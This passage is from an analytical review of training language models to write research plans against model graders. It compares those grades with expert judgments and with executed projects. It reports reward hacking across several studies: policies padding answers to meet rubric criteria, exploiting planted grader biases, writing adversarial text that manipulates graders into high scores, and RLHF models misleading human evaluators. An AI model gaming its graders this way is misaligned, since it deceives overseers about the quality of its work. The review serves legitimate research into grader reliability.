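| Goal alignment | 66.0% | 71.1% |
| Novel insight | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Scientific soundness | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Execution quality | 71.9% | 66.3% |
| Expected research impact | 73.5% | 71.6% |

Over the same stage, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 6.8% to 8.4% on the dataset and from 10.5% to 12.5% on PaperGym's own test of experimental design. But the trained model's advantage in soundness, which the judges were told to assess by considering baselines, controls and validation, shrank by about ten points. A developer watching only the share of criteria satisfied would miss this and conclude that training on grades had improved the designs.

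Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking. They argue that the model wrote longer answers to match more criteria, and that the added complexity lowered its marks on other qualities. They also point out that most of PaperGym's criteria concern the novelty of the method, which would help explain the large gain in novel insight. The training grader's instructions probably made the problem worse. Under these instructions, the grader gives no credit when an answer is too brief to demonstrate a complete methodology, but there is no similar rule for answers that are too long, and the reward formula has no length penalty. The KL penalty applied throughout this stage and did not prevent the problem.

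Of the results on research plans, this is the closest to overoptimization as theory describes it, because the rubric score rises while a separate measure of quality falls. The test set has 685 goals, so chance differences between goals would give the change in soundness a standard error of about 2.5 points, much less than the ten points observed. A second training run might still give a different result. The comparison between the two trained models is also indirect, because each competed with the untrained model and not with the other. Wang and colleagues call the judges "expert judges", but they are language models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1), so the fall in soundness also depends on language models' judgment of the text. The true loss is smaller than measured if these judges dislike long plans for reasons unrelated to design, and larger if added detail impresses them.

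### What human experts preferred

Goel and colleagues used human judges only at the end of their project. They recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 test goals, three experts compared a plan from the initial model with one from the checkpoint at step 100. They had 45 minutes for each judgment, or 225 hours in all. In a pilot, the researchers had caught an annotator using a language model to do the work. For the main study, they banned such help and hid instructions in white text to detect anyone who pasted the task into a model.

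| What the experts compared | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to a graduate student | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Predicted outcomes | 73.4% |
| Clarity of what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The soundness result is the most relevant to informativeness because the experts' instructions favored experiments that would give convincing evidence whether the hypothesis is right or wrong. The first 100 steps of training therefore probably did improve the designs, and the gain was probably not due only to a lenient grader.

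However, feasibility got worse. Both the experts and Claude-4-Sonnet judged that training made plans less efficient, while the training grader had scored the same quality as improving. So at the chosen checkpoint, before the overall scores diverged, training was already rewarding the policy for complexity that experts disliked. Goel and colleagues suggest that people using the plans can filter out the unnecessary steps. That requires recognizing them, which is easier for an experienced researcher than for the average graduate student the experts had in mind.

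The 70% is a share of individual judgments, and the experts seem to have agreed little about which particular plans were better. They unanimously preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the initial model's plan for 2. If each expert had independently preferred the trained model's plan with a probability of 70%, regardless of the goal, the expected numbers would be about 34 and 3. Tied scores complicate the comparison, but the results look more like a general preference for the trained model's plans than agreement about which of them were better. Averages over many plans are therefore much more reliable than the experts' judgments of any one plan.

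Language models did not reproduce the experts' verdicts well either. Goel and colleagues asked GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet to compare the same pairs, then compared the models' majority vote with the experts'. The two matched 69.2% of the time. Much of this would have happened by chance, since both usually favored the trained model. Cohen's κ corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

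This measure of agreement is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the three models together it was 0.297, which implies that chance would have produced agreement about 56% of the time. GPT-5-Thinking scored highest individually, at 0.441. Claude-4-Sonnet, the held-out grader whose scores had shown the divergence and were used to choose the checkpoint, scored only 0.076.

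This weakens but does not eliminate the evidence for a turning point near step 120. During training, Claude-4-Sonnet checked plans against rubrics rather than comparing them in pairs, and an average over many goals can show a trend even when individual grades are noisy. It was also much stricter than the experts, agreeing only about a third of the time when they marked a criterion as satisfied. A grader that is equally strict with every checkpoint can still detect a change between them. It would be a bigger problem if the grader's errors changed as the plans changed, for example if later plans adopted a style that experts find useful but the grader marks down.

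Claude-4-Sonnet's verdict on whether training improved the plans seems to depend on whether it scores them against a rubric or compares them directly. In medicine, the rubric scores it gave rose from 38.8% to 43.5% with training, but it preferred the trained model's plan in only 28.5% of direct comparisons. For preprints, the rubric scores rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, but it preferred the trained model's plan in only 29.3% of comparisons. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained models' plans in both cases. No human experts judged these plans, so it is unclear which verdict is right.

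The evidence from other fields is ambiguous in another way. The policy trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and 17.5% on preprints, relative to the untrained model's scores, and it did better on preprints than the policy trained on them. Goel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that their models learn what makes research plans good in general. But a policy that had learned what rubric graders generally reward would transfer just as well. Experts in those fields would have to judge the plans to distinguish between these explanations.

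### Why the result at step 100 doesn't extend to later checkpoints

The experts saw plans only from steps 0 and 100, so their ratings don't show how quality changed between those steps or whether it rose, leveled off, or fell afterward. Step 100 was also the checkpoint that scored highest with the held-out grader, so the study tested the policy at a favorable point and can't show how quickly its plans would have deteriorated with further training.

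Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reinforcement learning curve shows how large the difference could be. Suppose it held for plans, with quality peaking at step 100 and the policy's distance from its starting point growing in proportion to the number of steps. The plans would then lose about 39% of the quality gained by step 100 by step 200, and all of it by step 272, even though the training grader's score could rise the whole time. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has fitted that curve to expert judgments of research plans. Expert judgments of even one later checkpoint would have directly tested the decline that the held-out grader's scores seemed to show.

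### Preferences are not results

Win rates from expert comparisons can also hide how good a plan is in absolute terms. Fan and colleagues asked nine judges, mostly doctoral students, to compare research ideas in law, education and biotechnology, three fields outside the training data. In biotechnology, the trained model had a 100% win rate against its untrained version on feasibility, but that rate excludes the 6 of 14 pairs in which the judges rejected both ideas as bad. Against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the trained model won only 0% to 38.5% of feasibility comparisons, depending on the field. With about 15 pairs per comparison, these percentages are imprecise.

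Goel and colleagues' question about which plan would lead to better research comes closer to what matters. But the 73.4% who chose the trained model's plan were making a forecast, and no results exist to check it against. The experts could have missed a confounder in both plans, or been impressed by an analysis that would have proved uninformative.

They also had to assume that someone would implement each plan "to the word". Real teams cut steps when time or money runs out, and they have more reason to do so when a plan is harder to carry out. In the earlier example of a new training method, nearly all the expected information came from the equal-training control. A student who dropped that control from a complicated plan to save computing time would learn almost nothing about why the method worked, but the plan's grade would stay the same.

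## Training experiments on other kinds of written answer

In the experiments on research plans, nobody could check the grades against the results of a study. Experiments on other kinds of written answer use much the same training but allow something closer to such a check. Mathematics problems have known answers, programs pass or fail tests, and researchers can deliberately bias a grader to see whether the policy learns to exploit the bias.

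### Credits that stronger graders reject

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions that each had their own rubric. In each field they did one run with a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong training grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Three held-out graders from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in scores had to come from how the graders applied the criteria.

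Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They defined

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three held-out graders reject ÷ all newly credited criteria,

counting each criterion by its weight in the rubric. Suppose the training grader newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight, and all three held-out graders reject 8 of them. The exploitation rate is then 40%. A credit that even one held-out grader accepts doesn't count, so the rate probably understates the problem.

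| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the policy's new credits were for things that none of the three held-out graders found in the answers. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

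The weak grader had looked much better before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, it agreed with the majority of the held-out graders on 83% of criteria and wrongly credited only about 10%. That 10% is a share of all criteria, whereas the exploitation rate is a share of new credits only. A developer who tested a plan grader only on ordinary plans could get a similarly reassuring number, because the test would not measure errors among the credits that training adds. In the same test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, like the one Goel and colleagues used to grade plans, wrongly credited 37% of the medical criteria and 31% of the scientific ones. Goel and colleagues gave their grader a reference solution and told it to list weaknesses first, so it probably made fewer such errors on plans.

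Part of the rise in the exploitation rate may have occurred without the policy finding any new way to fool the grader, because once the policy has learned to meet the criteria it can really meet, the grader's mistakes will make up more of the remaining credits. But results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics by physicians, suggest that the answers did get worse. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one run in each setting. Their held-out graders are also language models, although these agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

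### Three ways to credit a criterion wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence what went wrong with each of 53,447 wrongly awarded credits, then grouped the descriptions. All of them fell into three types of failure, in similar proportions. The examples in this table are invented to show what each failure could look like in a research plan.

| Failure | Share of cases | Invented example |
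|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | A criterion asks for an ablation and a power analysis. The plan has only the ablation, and the grader credits it. |
| The grader treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | A criterion asks the plan to justify its baseline. The plan names a well-known baseline without giving a reason, and the grader supplies one. |
| The grader matches the topic instead of the exact requirement | 29.4% | A criterion asks for a control model that gets an equal amount of ordinary training. The plan has a paragraph on why controls matter, and the grader credits it. |

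The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. A better plan grader would therefore probably make fewer errors of the same kinds.

Clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent these three failures. The graders already had instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, yet partial credit was still the most common failure. Goel and colleagues' guidelines include similar rules that a plan must cover everything a criterion requires and give specific details. Their grader must check for violations of these rules before deciding, which may work better than a general warning, but Goel and colleagues did not measure the three failures.

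### When the rubric is the problem

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the medical run with the strong grader, where misapplied criteria were less of a problem. They asked the three held-out models to compare answers from the trained and untrained policies. The models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

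On a seven-point scale, training raised the completeness of the answers by 1.07 points but lowered their factual correctness by 0.85, their relevance by 1.10 and their conciseness by 2.91. The answers also became much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. The judges might have given lower scores because they disliked long answers, but the increase in incorrect claims supports their judgment that the answers got worse.

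Training with a stronger grader reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. The science run with the strong grader was the best of the four, but its trained policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

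The likely cause is the imbalance in the rubrics, which put 90.2% of the weight on criteria that reward the presence of content (presence-based) and only 8.6% on criteria that reward correctness or the absence of faults (absence-based). During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplying each change by its weight gives a gain in reward of about 13 points. The reward would still have risen by about 9 points if the policy had stopped satisfying absence-based criteria altogether. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on a rubric with different weights.

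Rubrics for research plans may share this bias when a model extracts them from published papers. Papers describe what the researchers did but seldom list the confounders their designs avoided or the analyses they decided weren't worth running. Having people write the rubrics might not help much, as presence-based criteria make up 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's human-written rubrics.

The seven guidelines in Goel and colleagues' system work against this bias, because several of them penalize undesirable features, such as overlooked flaws and needless cost. However, the grader applies them only to the part of the plan that addresses each criterion. An unnecessary experiment unrelated to any criterion may therefore have no downside for the policy except the words it takes up. Sorting the criteria for plans as Mahmoud and colleagues sorted theirs would be an easy way to measure the bias.

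### More accepted answers, but no more correct ones

With mathematics problems, researchers can compare a grader's verdicts with the right answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. The graders had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each saw a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer. The grader's confidence that the solution was correct set the reward. The study covered 12 combinations of policy and grader, with two to four runs of each. These are some of the results after 150 steps.

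| Policy | Grader | Answers the grader accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 cells where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, about one standard error, so there may have been small gains that he did not detect. When he rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the graders caused that policy's earlier lack of improvement. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the correct reward, so its flat accuracy may have had other causes.

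The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent. In one that the 7-billion-parameter grader accepted, the policy correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. A plan can fail similarly if every part is sensible except the comparison its conclusion depends on.

These graders rewarded plausible mistakes from the start, so Wang did not find the early improvement that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. He tested only one kind of problem, and his graders answered yes or no without reasoning first. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction, and he says he checked the results.

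### Does the grader need to be accurate, or more capable than the policy?

Wang designed the study to test two explanations of how quickly and how badly a policy fools its grader: how much more capable the grader is than the policy (the capability gap), and how accurate the grader is regardless of the policy. If the gap matters, developers training a plan writer need a better grader each time they train a better policy, but if accuracy matters, a good grader could remain useful for longer.

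Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) support the capability-gap explanation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They weakened a grader by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it much easier to mislead. But this change reduced both the grader's accuracy and its capability relative to the policy, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

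Wang measured a grader's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. He defined the capability gap as

gap = log(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)) − log(a ÷ (1 − a)),

where a is the policy's accuracy before training. The 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen grader have a gap of 2.40, while the 1.5B policy and the 7B Qwen grader have a gap of 1.49. If the gap determined the pace, the 3B grader should have held out at least as long. Instead, the policy fooled it about 3.5 times sooner. A second pair of cells that Wang had chosen in advance also contradicted the capability-gap explanation.

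He also measured what fraction of its original ability to reject wrong answers each grader lost. For example, a grader that first rejects 80% of wrong answers and later only 40% has lost half. Over the 12 cells, this loss had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). More accurate graders tended to lose less, but 12 cells aren't enough to show that accuracy explains the loss better than the gap does. With only two policies, the gap is a transformed AUC minus one of two constants, so the two measures are hard to separate.

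The study also provides little evidence about graders that are less capable than the policy, the situation that most concerns Kenton and colleagues. Only one grader was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems (58.5% against 61%). Goel and colleagues' plan grader was a frozen copy of the initial policy, so the two started out equally capable, and then the policy improved while the grader stayed the same. The rubric and reference solution gave the grader an advantage, but nobody has measured how large it was.

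A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't reliably predict how well it holds up when policies are trained on it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold grader for answers to everyday instructions. They trained smaller graders to reproduce its scores, then trained policies on those graders. Graders that gave a score without reasoning first led to severe reward hacking at every size, though larger ones delayed it and allowed the gold score to peak higher. Giving the largest of them a rubric for each instruction raised its agreement with the gold grader from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but the policies still learned to exploit it. A KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking either.

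Two of the graders that reasoned before scoring had almost the same agreement with the gold grader, 85.94 and 85.99. Liu and colleagues taught the first to imitate the gold grader's reasoning, and policies trained against it eventually earned high gold scores. They trained the second only on whether its scores were right, and policies trained against it earned high scores from it but not from the gold grader. A developer comparing the two graders on a fixed test would have had no reason to expect such different outcomes.

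Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, found a similar mismatch. Specialized reward models did much better than their checklist-based grader on a standard test of graders, but were generally worse for training. This is probably because a fixed test contains answers from before training, while the policy moves toward answers that the test doesn't include. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a grader's accuracy declines during training may matter more than how accurate it is. Measuring that decline for plan graders would require expert judgments of plans from several training checkpoints.

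Together, these studies support choosing the more accurate of two otherwise similar graders, as Mahmoud and colleagues' results do, but they don't justify trusting a grader just because it was accurate before training.

### Answers that also fool held-out graders

The high gold scores that Liu and colleagues saw were misleading. When they read the answers from their most successful policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was writing adversarial text that manipulated the grader into giving a high score. They inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy. They rewrote the gold grader's instructions several times to target the strategy, but the grader still failed to detect it.

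The strategy also worked on a grader from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the policy's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model, about 90% of the time. A developer relying on held-out scores would have concluded that training had gone very well.

In the settings where reasoning graders led to high gold scores, those scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Goel and colleagues' comparisons on plans ended around step 200, so the absence of obvious tricks in their plans says little about longer training. (Steps aren't directly comparable between studies, because each can cover a different number of answers.)

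Anyone reading Liu and colleagues' adversarial answers would have noticed that something was wrong, but a reader is less likely to notice that a plan lacks a control. If several held-out models all tend to score such plans too highly, their agreement is much less reassuring than the number of models suggests.

### Planted biases and favored words

A natural grader has many biases at once, which makes it difficult to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this by planting known biases, using two copies of a model as graders. One graded the answer normally, and the other checked only for the favored feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found it. The researchers could then track the reward with and without the bonus.

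The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers think the favored feature was too rare in the other two for the policy to discover it in time. Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was a rigid answer format, which the untrained model could produce only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Most signs of rigor in a plan are closer to favored words than to a rigid format, since any model can write that it will use five random seeds. A policy that learns that these signs are rewarded could therefore adopt them quickly.

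The damage depended on the bias. Ordinary training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for certain words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. Scores on Arena-Hard sometimes barely changed. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's grader also rewards some of the same features, which would be another case of a held-out grader failing to detect the problem.

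The bonus of 0.5 is deliberately large, so these experiments don't show how quickly a policy would exploit a natural bias. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a natural bias in a commercial contract-review system. One language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the instructions of the model that reviewed clauses. A grader then compared the reviewer's explanations with human reviewers' explanations. The grader favored certain terms, and the optimizer came to instruct the reviewer to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

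The optimizer in this system changed only the instructions, not any model's weights, so a research agent could similarly overoptimize a plan grader by revising a prompt for writing plans. The case also shows a risk in grading against a reference, as Goel and colleagues do with solutions taken from papers. A grader can reward a plan for sharing the paper's vocabulary even if its design is different, and penalize an equally good design described in different words. Wahi saw a similar mistake when a grader rejected a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. The report used only 9 to 100 cases per set, and its pass rates come from single runs, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain.

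### Human graders

People can be misled too, but the best-known experiment on this is now disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a model that imitates human judgments. The researchers then paid people to decide whether each output was correct, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

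People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, but correctness barely improved. In one of the two question-answering experiments, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. Some answers supported the wrong choice with selective or invented evidence, and some programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

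Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one experiment, and the result did not support the original claim. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic.

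The original percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people, though a single rerun doesn't establish what would happen in the other settings. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Results in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) are consistent with that claim. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, but on the Marketplace benchmark the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and selectively true statements.

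It is uncertain how this applies to experts who grade plans. Goel and colleagues' experts had 45 minutes per comparison, and their verdicts were not used in the reward, so training did not directly reward the policy for exploiting their weaknesses. On the other hand, Wen and colleagues' evaluators could run a program to see whether it worked, which an expert reading a plan can't do.

### Biases that exist before training

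A grader can favor the wrong text even when no policy has trained on its scores. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a research agent write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written machine-learning papers. The agent predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, so its papers were close to research plans. A language model then reviewed both sets.

The AI-written paper got the higher score in 66% of pairs and the human-written one in 26%, with the rest tied. People judged the 15 pairs where the AI paper's lead was largest, and chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. Because overrating was most likely in these pairs, the percentages don't show how often the reviewer was wrong overall.

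Style seems to explain part of the preference. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text in human papers while keeping the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. The AI papers were shorter than the human ones, so the reviewer was not simply rewarding length. The reviewer also tended to score human papers lower when their abstracts contained more negative words, such as words about risks and limitations. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that language-model reviewers can also accept convincing papers with no sound research behind them.

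A general bias toward AI-written text might do little harm in GRPO, because all the plans in a group come from the same policy and would be scored higher by a similar amount. A bias against negative statements could do more harm. If only one plan in a group describes how its hypothesis could fail, the grader may score it lower, and training would then make such descriptions less common. Those descriptions often explain what a negative result would mean.

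### What carries over to research plans

Graders misapplying criteria and policies exploiting gaps in rubrics are probably the problems that carry over best to plan grading, because plan graders also check text against a list of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same failures in two fields and with two very different graders. PaperGym's results on plans also resemble theirs, in that answers satisfied more criteria as another measure of quality got worse.

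The sizes of these effects don't carry over to plan graders, because the 65% exploitation rate was measured with one policy, one grader and one set of medical rubrics. Format rules also matter, since Mahmoud and colleagues' answers could satisfy more criteria by growing longer, while Goel and colleagues' plans had to stay within 750 words.

Plans also fail differently from answers. False claims make a medical answer worse, and a wrong sum makes a mathematics solution incorrect. A research plan mostly describes what the researchers intend to do, so every sentence in it can be true even if the study would reveal almost nothing. Fact-checking would miss that problem, and there is no answer key for how informative a study would be.

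Training may improve plans more, at least at first, than the mathematics results suggest. Wang's graders had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, and his policies showed no detectable improvement in accuracy. Goel and colleagues' grader had both, and experts preferred the plans produced after 100 steps of training. Plans therefore seem more likely to improve early and then decline than not to improve at all.

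## Studies that carried plans out after they were graded

The most direct way to check a plan's grade is to carry out the plan and look at the results. Few groups have done this, because each plan can take weeks of skilled work. The largest test so far covers 43 research ideas in natural language processing. Experts' scores for those ideas poorly predicted other experts' scores for the finished projects.

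### How the ideas were written and graded

The ideas came from an earlier project, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which paid 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each and had an AI agent write ideas on the same seven topics. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, which kept the experiments cheap enough for other people to run later. Writers followed a template that included a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan, so the ideas were in effect short research plans. The human ideas averaged about 900 words and the AI ones about 1,200.

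The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic it retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 seed ideas, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The same model then ranked the full proposals in a five-round Swiss tournament, which pairs proposals with similar records and awards a point for each comparison won. One set of 49 AI ideas came directly from the top of this ranking. Si picked a second set of 49 by hand, and only 17 ideas appeared in both.

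A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and in a small test experts could not tell which ones people had written. Then 79 experts reviewed the ideas blind. On average, they rated the ranker's choices 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were closer, at 4.85 and 4.68.

These reviewers barely agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other group put those ideas in the same half only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85) but hardly at all with their feasibility scores (0.10), so an idea could score well even if reviewers thought it would be hard to carry out.

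### What happened when researchers did the work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited researchers to carry out the ideas. Participants chose their preferred topics, and each received a random idea on one of those topics without learning whether a person or a model had written it. They could change experimental details but not the core method. Forty-three people completed one idea each (24 from AI and 19 from humans), spending an average of 103 hours, and wrote short papers on the results. Then 58 expert reviewers judged the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

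| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before → after | Change | Human ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

The effectiveness score was a forecast before the work and a judgment of the actual results afterward. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Careless execution doesn't seem to be the reason, because reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones) and equally for code quality. However, participants spent about 19 more hours on the average human idea, which could explain a little of the difference.

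After execution, the human ideas scored higher than the AI ideas on every measure, but this reversal is much less certain than the finding that the AI ideas' scores fell more. The human ideas' lead is significant on most measures if every review counts as an independent observation. However, each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project aren't independent. When Si and colleagues treated each idea as one observation, the lead wasn't significant on any measure.

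Scores before and after execution had little relation. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For the overall score, it was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. Excitement had a correlation of −0.32 among AI ideas, so the ideas that most excited reviewers tended to produce less exciting papers. These estimates are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Noisy reviews would also weaken the correlation, even if the plans' underlying quality predicted the results well. A few reviewers' scores were therefore of little use for choosing among these ideas, but plans could still contain useful information about results.

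The scores after execution also do not directly measure how informative a plan was. Reviewers scored effectiveness by whether the new method beat established baselines, so a well-designed study with a clear negative result would score poorly. The soundness score comes closer, because it covers whether the experiments were designed well enough to test the hypothesis. Human ideas averaged 5.38 on soundness and AI ideas 4.73. But reviewers had not scored soundness before execution, so it is unknown whether the AI plans had looked sounder than they were.

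### What reviewers noticed only after the experiments

Many of the first reviewers had made their scores conditional on the experiments succeeding. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", and added that the method might not work at all. After execution, nearly all reviewers discussed how well the method performed. So some of the drop in scores happened because hopeful assumptions proved wrong, even though nothing in the text had deceived the reviewers.

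However, reviewers also began to notice problems that were already visible in the plan. They criticized unsuitable metrics, missing baselines and ablations, and the resources needed to run the method. One project had compared its method "only … with the simplest baselines despite well-acknowledged benchmarks". Reviewers had rarely discussed such details when they read the ideas, which suggests that seeing experiments makes people think harder about experimental design. A plan grader has to examine the design this carefully without results to prompt it.

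Some plans earned credit for work that nobody went on to do. One AI idea proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The participant who carried out the idea replaced the human ratings with a language model's to save time and money, and a later reviewer named the lack of manual evaluation as a weakness. Participants made the same substitution in six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. Another AI idea called for a dataset that did not exist.

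These cases show how a policy could exploit a plan grader, since promising a large human study takes almost no effort, but they explain only a small part of the drop. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to experimental details. When Si and colleagues left out the six ideas with substituted ratings, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

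### Whether optimization caused the drop

Nobody trained the AI agent on these experts' scores, or on any scores for research plans, so the results don't show that it had learned to fool expert graders. Claude's general training on human preferences may have taught it to write appealing proposals, but neither study tested that.

The ranker did apply some best-of-n selection pressure, picking 4 to 11 ideas per topic from about 200. For this selection to raise experts' scores, its rankings would have to match theirs. But when Si and colleagues tested it on the ideas that experts had scored highest and lowest, it was right only 53.3% of the time. It had done better on conference submissions that the researchers had converted into proposals, picking the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs. The people who wrote those papers already knew their results, which may have shaped the method descriptions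 and made the task easier. Since the ranker predicted experts' opinions little better than chance, it can't have pushed the plans far toward what experts overrate.

Regression to the mean could also account for some of the drop, because scores that are high partly by luck tend to be lower the second time. The human ideas don't fully control for this, because no grader had selected them from a larger pool, so luck had raised their first scores less. They do control for changes that affect both groups, such as stricter standards for finished papers, which may be why their overall score fell by 0.63.

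The averages from the 2024 study allow a rough check on the size of this effect. For expected effectiveness, the ranker's 49 AI ideas averaged 5.48 and the 49 that Si picked averaged 5.57, but the 24 AI ideas that people later completed had averaged 6.00. The 49 human ideas averaged 5.10, and the 19 that people later completed had averaged 4.83. By chance, the AI ideas in the follow-up started about half a point above their pool, and the human ideas about a quarter of a point below theirs.

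If those departures were entirely luck in the ratings, it is fairer to compare the scores after execution with the averages for the full pools. Effectiveness then falls by about 1.4 points for AI ideas and 0.3 for human ones. The gap between the drops shrinks from 1.8 points to about 1.1, so luck could explain around 40% of the original gap. Some of the departure was probably real, which would make the correction smaller.

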